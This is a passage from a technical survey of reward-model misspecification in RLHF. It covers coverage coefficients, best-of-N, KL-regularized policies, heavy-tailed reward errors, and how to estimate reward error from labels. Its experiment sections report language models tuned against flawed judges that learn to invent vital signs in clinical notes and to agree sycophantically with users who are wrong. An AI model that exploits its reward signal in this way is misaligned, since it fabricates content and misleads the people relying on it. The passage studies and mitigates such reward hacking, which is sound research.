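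Replacing r* in the coefficient with the best approximating function f̄ can keep the coefficient finite. But the coefficient then controls only f̂ − f̄, and the error f̄ − r* under the comparator remains a separate term, as the transfer error did for policy gradients. Measuring coverage on reward differences removes harmless errors that depend only on the prompt, but the learner still cannot determine how large the remaining error is on responses outside the data.

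### When only the ranking matters

Best-of-N sampling discards even more information than differencing. It uses only the order of the scores, so applying any increasing function to them, such as doubling, does not change its output. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that squared reward error is therefore a poor measure of a reward model for this method. They propose the pairwise error ε_pw, the probability that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two responses from π_ref is better. A tie under only one of them counts as half a disagreement.

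They also replace the average true reward with the win rate, the probability that a policy's response is better than a fresh response from π_ref, with ties counting half. Regret is then the comparator's win rate minus the learner's.

For this kind of regret, best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when N is well chosen. Its regret is at most of order

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + excess(N/log(1/ε_pw)),

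where excess(M) is the average under π_ref of the amount by which the comparator's density ratio exceeds M. The first term is the cost of overoptimization and grows with N, because best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as π_ref does. The second measures how much of the comparator's behavior is too rare to find in a sample of that size. With the best N, the bound is of order

√(ε_pw · (C(π_comp) − 1)),

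up to logarithms. Sriraman and Block prove a lower bound of the same form for every algorithm that only samples from π_ref and scores the samples.

This differs from, but does not conflict with, the result of Huang, Block and colleagues, who found best-of-N suboptimal for squared error and average reward. Their lower bound relies on rare responses with very different true rewards, which hardly affect the win rate against typical responses from π_ref. The new bound still multiplies the error by a coverage factor.

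Best-of-N can also still get worse as N grows. Sriraman and Block prevent this by drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M. The regret is then at most of order

excess(M) + M · ε_pw + 1/N,

so with M fixed, extra samples cannot increase the bound. They prove that the chi-squared penalty, which was optimal for average reward, can be worse than this rule by any constant factor when the goal is a high win rate.

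If the win rate is measured against another policy, such as a stronger language model, the overoptimization term also grows in proportion to the largest density ratio between that policy and π_ref. This ratio may be very large if the policy differs greatly from π_ref.

#### How the two errors differ

Neither kind of error bounds the other. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves ε_pw at zero but can make the squared error large. Conversely, if a tenth of the responses are clearly good and the rest are nearly tied, tiny random errors can scramble the order of the nearly tied ones. Sriraman and Block show that ε_pw can then stay above 0.2 while the squared error goes to zero.

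In the two-response example, suppose the true rewards are 0.6 for a1 and 0.3 for a2, and the reward model scores a2 at 0.8. The model is wrong about every pair that contains both responses, so ε_pw is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02. Always giving a2 instead of a1 lowers the win rate by 0.5 and the average reward by 0.3. If the true reward of a2 were 0.599, the win rate would still fall by 0.5, but the average reward would fall by only 0.001.

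Conversely, Sriraman and Block prove that the regret in average reward can be arbitrarily large even when both ε_pw and the excess term are close to zero, although their construction needs rewards with no upper limit. The win rate is a reasonable goal when people can judge only which of two answers is better. But if a few answers are far more harmful than the rest, the size of the reward error matters, and ε_pw does not measure it.

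## Reward error under KL-regularized policies

RLHF systems rarely pick the single response with the highest score. They usually train a policy to earn a high fitted reward while staying close to π_ref, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reward function f, the policy maximizes

E_π[f] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π/π_ref)].

Here β > 0 is the strength of the KL penalty. The solution reweights π_ref by an exponential of the reward:

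π_f(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(f(x, a)/β) / Z_f(x),

where Z_f(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. A large β keeps the policy near π_ref, and a small β makes it nearly greedy. Write π* for the policy that the true reward r* produces.

In the earlier bounds, the comparator's coverage coefficient multiplied the reward error but did not depend on it. Under KL regularization, the policy's probabilities depend exponentially on the estimated reward, so reward error changes them. If the next dataset comes from that policy, the error also affects the coverage coefficient.

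### How reward error changes coverage

Iterated RLHF collects new responses from the tuned policy and fits the reward again. The relevant coverage coefficient is then

C(π*|π_f) = E_{π*}[π*/π_f],

which has π_f in place of π_ref. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, bound this coefficient by the difference between the two rewards. With g = f − r*, the calculation at one prompt starts from

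C(π*|π_f) = E_{π*}[e^(−g/β)] · E_{π*}[e^(g/β)].

The first factor comes from dividing the two exponentials, and the second is the ratio of Z_f to its counterpart for r*. Subtracting a constant b from g leaves the product unchanged, because shifts that depend only on the prompt cancel. Therefore

C(π*|π_f) ≤ smallest over b of (E_{π*}[exp(|g − b|/β)])².

The average on the right is an exponential moment of the error. If |g| is at most ε_inf everywhere, as it is when f is the best sup-norm approximation f̄, the bound becomes

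C(π*|π_f) ≤ exp(2ε_inf/β).

For β = 0.1, the coefficient is at most 2.7 when the error is 0.05 and at most 403 when it is 0.3. A sixfold increase in the error raises the bound about 150 times. The bound is somewhat loose, because an error that makes one factor large makes the other small. The largest possible product is ¼(e^(ε_inf/β) + e^(−ε_inf/β))², which is 1.3 and 101 in the two cases and still grows exponentially.

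A small reward error in the data norm does not guarantee a small exponential moment. A response with probability p and error s adds p · s² to the mean squared error but p · e^(s/β) to the exponential moment. With p = 0.0001, s = 1 and β = 0.1, these contributions are 0.0001 and 2.2.

Error functions A and B from the running example both have a data norm of 0.05. Let the true rewards be 0.5 for a1 and 0.9 for a2, with β = 0.1. B shifts both rewards equally, so π_f equals π* and the coefficient is 1. If f underrates a2 by 0.5, as A allows, π* chooses a2 36% of the time but π_f chooses it 0.4% of the time, and the coefficient is about 35. The coefficient for π_ref is 13, so data from π_f would cover π* worse than data from π_ref.

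### Regret as an average of variances

From here on, regret means the loss in the KL-regularized objective under r*, with π* as the comparator. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, derive an exact formula for it at a single prompt. Let r_t = (1 − t)f + t · r*, and let π_t be the corresponding policy, so that π_t moves from π_f to π* as t goes from 0 to 1. Then

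regret = β · KL(π_f‖π*) = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · Var_{π_t}(g) dt.

The proof uses A(t), the logarithm of the normalizing factor for r_t. Its first derivative is the average of −g/β under π_t, and its second derivative is the variance of g/β under π_t. The KL divergence is A(1) − A(0) − A′(0), which equals the integral by Taylor's theorem.

The distributions that matter are therefore the policies between π_f and π*, with more weight on those near π_f. The regret also depends on the square of the error. If |g| is at most ε everywhere, its variance is at most ε² under any policy, so

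regret ≤ ε²/(2β).

When β = 0.1 and the error is 0.05, this is 0.0125. The sup-norm bound again has no coverage coefficient. With unlimited data, the earlier 4ε_inf guarantee for disagreement-based regression therefore gives an offline regret of at most 8ε_inf²/β.

Huang, Li and colleagues also prove that C(π*|π_f) is at most one plus a constant times regret/β. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the constant is about 485 million, so a regret of 0.0125 gives a coverage bound of about 60 million, compared with 2.7 from the exponential moment. They suggest that the exponential-moment bound may sometimes be tighter, but do not use it elsewhere in their paper.

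The squared error also speeds up learning when F contains r*. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) show in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that the number of records needed for a small regret u then grows like 1/u instead of 1/u². In their two-stage online method, coverage sets a minimum amount of data but does not multiply the 1/u term. When F does not contain r*, the approximation error remains even once that minimum is met.

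To bound the regret by the error on a single distribution q, Dandapanthula and colleagues replace each variance along the path with the variance under q:

regret ≤ (K/(2β)) · Var_q(g).

The coverage factor K is the largest value of π_t/q over all responses and all t from 0 to 1. If q is π_ref, Var_q(g) is at most the squared data norm. For rewards and functions between 0 and 1, K can be as large as e^(1/β), or about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

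In the next table, the true rewards are 0.6 for a1 and 0.3 for a2, but f scores a2 at 0.8. The data norm is 0.05 in every row, and q is π_ref.

| β | Probability of a2 under π_f | Regret | K | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.003 | 1.5 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 0.028 | 6.9 | 0.086 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.16 | 36 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.39 | 99.6 | 6.2 |

As β falls, the overrated response becomes more likely under π_f, and K grows with it. The other response is 99 times as likely as a2 under π_ref, so π_f prefers a2 once the score difference of 0.2 exceeds β ln 99, which happens when β falls below about 0.044.

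### Choosing which responses to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues use the bound to decide which responses to label when only a few can be labeled. A developer can score responses with a judge j, such as a language model, but can obtain the true reward for only n of them. The developer corrects the judge with these n labels, then tunes the policy against the corrected reward. The choice of q determines which responses receive labels.

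K depends on the unknown r*, so the method assumes that r* and the corrected reward both lie in a known convex set around j. For each response, it finds the highest probability that any policy tuned to a reward in the set could assign. Scaling these maxima to sum to one gives a distribution called the envelope. A theorem by Shtarkov shows that the envelope minimizes the worst-case K over the set. It therefore minimizes an upper bound on the regret, but not necessarily the regret itself.

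For a set of rewards within M of j in the sup norm, a response with probability s under the judge-tuned policy π_j has a maximum of

s / (s + (1 − s) · e^(−2M/β)).

The main version of the method limits the variance of the judge's error under π_j and caps the error's range at S. This replaces 2M with the smaller of M/√(s(1 − s)) and S. In both versions, the envelope gives more weight to responses that are rare under π_j. If j is the faulty reward from the table, with β = 0.1 and M = 0.5, the envelope gives a1 and a2 about half the labels each. If the responses came from π_ref instead, only one label in a hundred would go to a2.

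A sampler can draw from π_j and reject some responses, or it can tune the policy with an added bonus for rare responses. Rejection needs many proposals for each accepted sample when S/β is large. In one small simulation, it needed about 240,000.

The analysis also covers a model with m bad responses that share a small total probability p under π_ref. The judge overrates all of them, and a label corrects only the response that receives it. Correcting every error takes on the order of (m/p) · log m labels when responses are drawn from π_ref, but only about m · log m when they are drawn from the envelope. No other query distribution improves on the envelope by more than a constant factor. However, the envelope does not separate harmful rare responses from harmless ones in advance. In simulations with four bad responses that the judge overrated by different amounts, the envelope removed more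 than 90% of the regret within 16 labels when there were 5 responses in total, but needed up to 64 labels when there were 17.

#### Clinical notes and agreement with users

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the reference labels for eight notes, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's scoring rules. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

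| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Tuned, labels on the original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Tuned, labels on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two tuned models differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. The reference was a language model, so the scores do not establish clinical accuracy.

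The other experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had endorsed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement. The model was originally wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the model's own answers, the error rate was still above 33%, while the same number of envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%. The tuned policies were computed exactly, so training problems did not affect the comparison between the two sets of labels.

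Both experiments show the value of labeling responses that the original model rarely gives, but neither shows that the envelope is necessary, because Dandapanthula and colleagues report that labels on responses from π_j also worked. Labeling responses from π_j reveals those that the judge overrates, because tuning makes them common, but can miss good responses that the judge underrates, because tuning makes them rare. The envelope is designed to reveal both kinds of error if its assumption about the judge holds, which the researchers acknowledge usually cannot be verified.

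### Pointwise misspecification in online learning

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that collects its own data. At each prompt, the learner gives a response, observes a noisy reward and fits f by least squares. It then adds to f an uncertainty bonus that includes the known error level ε_inf, and uses the resulting optimistic reward in the exponential formula for the next policy.

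They measure misspecification pointwise, by ε_inf. Over T rounds, the total regret is with high probability at most of order

(1/β) · (d · log(|F|T/δ) + T · ε_inf²),

where d is a version of the eluder dimension, a measure of the complexity of F. Per round, the misspecification term is ε_inf²/β, the same order as the fixed-error bound above. No coverage coefficient multiplies it. For decisions over H steps, they prove a similar result with H³ in front of the misspecification term.

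These guarantees do not apply to a fixed dataset. The online proof sums the uncertainty bonuses on the responses the learner gives, and each response produces new data that reduces later bonuses. An offline learner cannot collect such data.

Hong and colleagues describe extending the guarantees to on-policy measures of misspecification as an important direction for future work. Such measures average the error over the learner's own responses, as the local bounds of Li and Yang do. An average would be natural here because the regret formula contains only variances under particular policies. But these policies change with the fitted reward, so a small average error under π_ref or under one earlier policy is not enough.

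### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when reward errors have no upper limit. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. A heavy-tailed error has an infinite exponential moment for every β, even if its mean square is finite.

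"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the fitted reward is heavy-tailed under π_ref, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average fitted reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π_ref. The policy produces responses with a fitted reward above t about c/t of the time, where c is a constant that can be chosen as large as desired. This adds at least about c to the average, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. If the true reward is light-tailed, a vanishing KL divergence cannot change its average much, so the policy is essentially no better than π_ref despite its high fitted reward.

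For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so its mean square is finite. The table shows how far a policy must diverge from the reference policy to raise the average score by about 1.

| Size of the error | Probability under π_ref | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a thousand | 0.013 | About 1,000 |
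| Above 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | About 1,000,000 |

The more extreme policy has a smaller KL penalty but a much larger chi-squared coverage penalty. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a finite data norm and a bounded coverage coefficient limit the average error. A bound on the KL divergence gives no such limit when the exponential moment is infinite.

The result is different for light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. They acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice.

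In tests for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, the rewards mostly appeared light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence that Starling scored at 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. A policy that produced that sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. This is evidence against catastrophic failure in these models, but the tests measured the tails of the rewards, which are only indirect evidence of how the errors behave.

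The theorem also shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents the catastrophe. Most of the theory above assumes bounded rewards, which rules out the catastrophe, but the exponential moment can still be very large when β is small. Hong and colleagues assume a bounded true reward and light-tailed noise, and leave heavy-tailed settings to future work.

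## Whether the error can be estimated from data

A regret bound is of limited use to a learner that cannot estimate its error term, and some methods need a value for that term before they start. With some care, a learner can estimate the data-norm error from ordinary labels. It cannot bound the sup-norm error from above using any sample without further assumptions, and to estimate the comparator error it needs labels on responses that the dataset may not contain.

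### Separating reward error from label noise

The held-out squared loss of a fitted reward f̂ equals ‖f̂ − r*‖_data² plus the noise variance, so the lowest possible loss is the noise variance, which is the loss of r*. If labels are yes or no and the true rewards are all close to 0.5, the noise variance is about 0.25. A model whose error has a data norm of 0.05 then has a held-out loss of about 0.2525. If the labels had no noise, the same loss would mean an error with a data norm of about 0.5.

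Held-out loss can still rank candidate functions, but it does not show how far the best of them is from r*.

Repeated labels solve this problem. Let two people rate the same response independently, giving labels r and r', and let f̂ be a function fitted on other records. Then

E_ref[(f̂ − r)(f̂ − r')] = ‖f̂ − r*‖_data².

Each label is r* plus mean-zero noise, and the noise in one label is independent of the noise in the other, so every term containing noise averages to zero. The same product works for preference data if choices are coded as 0 or 1 and predicted preference probabilities replace f̂, but it then measures the error in probabilities instead of reward differences.

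Small errors take many labels to measure this way. With yes-or-no labels and true rewards near 0.5, the standard error after m pairs of labels is about 0.25/√m, so measuring a squared error of 0.0025 with a standard error half that size takes about 40,000 pairs. If the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the error is the same on every response, about 100 pairs are enough. A deterministic checker, such as a program that compares final answers, has no noise, so one label per response is enough.

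The two labels must also be independent. If the same invented citation misleads both raters, their shared mistake counts as model error and the estimate is too high. A bias common to all raters is worse because it becomes part of the average label, and hence of r*, so more labels from the same raters cannot reveal it.

The product measures misspecification and estimation error together. For an exact least-squares fit, the training loss helps separate them. On average, it is at most the noise variance plus ε_data², because the fit does at least as well on its own sample as the best function in F. The average held-out loss is at least that sum. If the training loss is 0.251, the held-out loss 0.254 and the noise variance 0.25, these bounds suggest that ε_data² is between 0.001 and 0.004. A neural network that memorizes its training labels has a training loss near zero, which gives no useful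 lower limit.

The prompts used to collect reward data can also differ from those used to evaluate the policy, a distinction made in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026). If coding prompts make up 1% of the labeled data and 10% of actual use, errors on them get ten times as much weight in use as in the norm measured on the data. This is true even if the policy is π_ref, so the coverage coefficient must include the ratio of prompt probabilities.

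### Guessing the pessimism level

The density-ratio penalty γ√C(π) requires γ to be at least the data norm of f̂ − r*. Lee and colleagues take γ from their regression theorem, which is why they need a limit on ε_data in advance. Their fallback uses only the largest absolute values of the functions and rewards, R_F and R_max:

ε_data² ≤ 2R_F² + 2R_max².

If both are 1, ε_data can be 2, which makes γ at least 2.8. In the two-response example, the penalty for always giving a2 is then about 28, so the learner would never choose a2, regardless of the data.

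A held-out estimate from repeated labels is a better basis for choosing γ. It measures the error of f̂ directly, so the learner does not need a separate bound on ε_data and only has to allow for sampling error.

Mistakes in the two directions have different consequences. Let γ now be the actual data norm of f̂ − r*, and let γ̂ be the value the learner uses in the penalty. The steps in the proof by Lee and colleagues then give

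regret ≤ (γ + γ̂)√C(π_comp) + (γ − γ̂)√C(π̂).

If γ̂ is too high, the second term is negative and the bound grows only in proportion to γ̂. If γ̂ is too low, the second term is positive and depends on the coverage of the learned policy, which may be extremely poor.

The table shows the learner's choice between always giving a1 and always giving a2 in two cases. In the first, the true rewards are 0.6 for a1 and 0.3 for a2, but the fitted reward for a2 is 0.8. In the second, the true rewards are 0.5 for a1 and 0.9 for a2, and the fit is exact.

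| Guess γ̂ | Fit overrates a2 (γ = 0.05) | Fit is exact (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Chooses a2, regret 0.3 | Chooses a2, no regret |
| 0.03 | Chooses a1, no regret | Chooses a2, no regret |
| 0.05 | Chooses a1, no regret | Chooses a1, regret 0.4 |
| 0.2 | Chooses a1, no regret | Chooses a1, regret 0.4 |

The guess of 0.03 works in both cases only by luck. If the true reward of a2 in the first case were 0.45 and its fitted reward were 0.95, the error in the data norm would still be 0.05, but the learner would choose a2 and lose 0.15.

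With the centered penalty, which uses √(C − 1), overestimating the error never makes the policy worse than π_ref, provided the learner may choose π_ref itself, but underestimating it can. A high guess is therefore preferable when π_ref is already acceptable, though the learner may miss improvements.

### Adapting to an unknown sup-norm error

Suppose f̂ is badly wrong on a group of responses with total probability 0.0001 under π_ref. A sample of 10,000 responses from π_ref misses the group with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. With about 30,000 responses, this probability falls to 5%, but the sample could still miss an even rarer group. A single noisy label from the group would also not be enough to determine the size of the error.

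A sample can show that ε_inf is large. If every function in F misses the reward of some carefully labeled response by at least 0.2, then ε_inf is at least 0.2. An upper limit requires an assumption, such as the smoothness condition that bounded the error of the table with k cells, because the reward of an unseen response could otherwise be anything within the allowed range.

A weaker guarantee is possible when labels have no noise. If f̂ is within 0.05 of the label on all of 10,000 fresh responses from π_ref, then with 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of π_ref's responses have larger errors. For a policy whose density ratios never exceed 100, at most 3% of responses do. If rewards and predictions are between 0 and 1, the policy's average error is therefore at most 0.08. The coverage factor of 100 multiplies only the 0.03%, which shrinks as the sample grows.

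Disagreement-based regression needs a threshold τ of at least 3ε_inf, and Amortila and colleagues show how to choose one without knowing ε_inf. They try the powers of two from a minimum τ_min up to 1. For each threshold, they shortlist the functions whose worst comparison with another function is small enough to be sampling noise. They then find the smallest threshold τ̂ such that some function is on the shortlists for τ̂ and every larger threshold, and return any such function.

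To see why this works, let τ* be the smallest threshold in the grid that is at least 3ε_inf. With high probability, the good function f̄ is on every shortlist from τ* upward. Those shortlists therefore have a member in common, so τ̂ is at most τ*. The returned function is then on the shortlist for τ*, so it has that threshold's guarantee.

Because each threshold is twice the previous one, τ* is less than 6ε_inf when 3ε_inf lies within the grid's range. With unlimited data, the bound on the squared error under any covered policy rises from 17ε_inf² to at most 50ε_inf². With limited data, the grid is coarse. For a thousand functions, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the grid's smallest threshold is 0.25, so the method treats all values of ε_inf below about 0.08 alike.

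However, a small τ̂ does not show that ε_inf is small. If F contains a single function, the method compares it only with itself, so every comparison is zero. The method then selects the smallest threshold in the grid, even if the function is off by 0.3 everywhere. A τ̂ above the smallest threshold is still evidence that ε_inf exceeds τ̂/6.

In the bandit, the learner can still use the result to choose a policy. The earlier pessimistic argument, whose penalty does not contain ε_inf, still applies and gives

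regret ≤ 14ε_inf + 2s√C(π_comp),

where s is the earlier estimation term with the number of thresholds added inside its logarithm. The penalty s√C(π) depends only on known quantities. The learner therefore gets a policy with this guarantee but no numerical limit on its regret. With the data norm, the learner can estimate the error, but it must do so before it can set the penalty.

### Labels on a policy's own responses

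If the comparator is a known policy, such as the previous version of a model, a developer can sample its responses and have them labeled. The regret formula contains the signed errors E_comp[r* − f̂] and E_π̂[f̂ − r*], and one label per response is enough to estimate them because the label noise in f̂ − r averages to zero. With rewards and predictions between 0 and 1, about 3,000 labeled responses are enough to estimate one of these averages to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

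If the developer has labels on both policies' responses, the difference between the two average labels estimates the regret without the reward model, but each new policy needs new labels.

Fresh labels can also help choose the pessimism level. A developer could train one policy for each of ten guesses and label 4,800 responses from each. With 95% probability, the policy with the highest average label would be within 0.05 of the best of the ten. This takes 48,000 labels and ten training runs, but it doesn't require a bound on ε_data.

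If the comparator is the unknown optimal policy, nobody can sample its responses. Labeling the trained policy's responses measures only that policy's part of the regret and can miss good responses that the reward model underrates.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as covariate shift under misspecification. The best reward approximation on the initial policy's responses may not be the best on a later policy's, so RLHF can fail to reach the optimal policy even with unlimited reward data and training. The paper reweights the existing labels toward the current policy, without collecting new ones.

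Reweighting can also estimate a known policy's signed error, since E_π[f̂ − r*] equals E_ref[w · (f̂ − r)]. Like the weighted value estimates described earlier, this estimate needs more records as C(π) grows, and it cannot measure the error on responses that π_ref never produces.

#### Learners that act and observe

An online learner receives labels on its own responses as it acts. Safe-FALCON, an algorithm by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, uses these labels to decide when to return to a safe policy because of misspecification.

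Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.8 for a2, whose true reward is 0.3. Detecting an error of this size takes 24 labels for a2. A policy that always gives a2 collects them in 24 rounds, while getting them from π_ref takes about 2,400 records.

The "offline regression oracles" in the title of their paper are subroutines that fit rewards to a batch of past records. The surrounding algorithm still chooses actions and collects new records. An offline learner can copy the regression step but not the test that determines when the algorithm retreats.

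Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, use a regression subroutine that makes predictions online. For linear rewards with d features and infinitely many actions, their total regret over T rounds is of order

d√T + ε√d · T,

up to logarithms, where ε is the misspecification level. The algorithm does not need to know ε. Dividing by T leaves an approximation term of ε√d per round, the same multiplier that appeared when a learner could choose its data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report similar guarantees for their own measure of average misspecification without needing an online oracle. They also avoid a master algorithm, a separate procedure that chooses among several learners.

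### Error before and after optimization

The sycophancy experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues shows how much the measured error can depend on the policy. It used 58 questions with two answers each, and the true reward was 0 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one.

The next table gives the share of wrong answers under each policy, where β is the KL strength. The last column is calculated from these shares, assuming that the judge overrates every wrong answer by the same amount and scores every correct answer accurately.

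| Policy | Wrong answers | Mean squared reward error, relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.1% | 1 |
| Tuned to the judge, β = 1 | 6.4% | 2.1 |
| Tuned to the judge, β = 0.5 | 12.6% | 4.1 |
| Tuned to the judge, β = 0.25 | 37.7% | 12 |
| Tuned to the judge, β = 0.125 | 89.5% | 29 |
| Tuned to the true reward, β = 0.25 | 0.06% | 0.02 |

The first row corresponds to the squared data norm, the next four to the error under the learned policy, and the last to the error under the comparator. The comparator error is close to zero because a policy tuned to the true reward almost never gives a wrong answer. This error therefore does not reflect the failure, which comes entirely from the learned policy's part of the regret.

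Finding these errors on the original model's responses takes many labels. Reaching all 116 possible answers to label took more than 14,000 draws on average from the original model, 1,055 from the judge-tuned policy, and 450 from the envelope. One label per answer is enough here because the true labels have no noise.

Labeling the tuned policy's responses works less well when the judge's mistakes differ in size. In the earlier simulation with four overrated responses, the tuned policy concentrated on the most overrated one, so labeling its responses corrected only that mistake. The regret stayed above 3.4 at every label budget, whereas 64 envelope labels brought it below 0.2. Another round of tuning and labeling could expose the next mistake, but each round requires more labels and another training run.

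In the clinical-note experiment, labeling the judge-tuned policy's responses reduced severe fabrications. After 64 training updates, the models wrote notes with severe fabrications in 29 of 192 cases when the labeled notes came from the original model, compared with 1 when they came from the judge-tuned policy and 4 when they came from the envelope.

A separate clinical test with Qwen2.5 models compared 1,600 notes before and after tuning to the uncorrected judge. The share with three or more invented vital signs rose from 0.8% to 22.1%, and the average reference score fell from 12.4 to 10.3 out of 18. These numbers show how often the policy exploits one known mistake in the judge, first on responses like those the data norm averages over and then on the learned policy's own responses. They do not give the average reward error in either norm, and they come from a single training seed.

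Neither experiment separates misspecification from estimation error. The judges followed written instructions and were not fitted to a reward dataset, so there is no class F whose best function could serve as a reference. Separating the two errors would require fitting the same class to increasingly large datasets and using repeated labels to measure how much error remains on responses from the original and the tuned policies.
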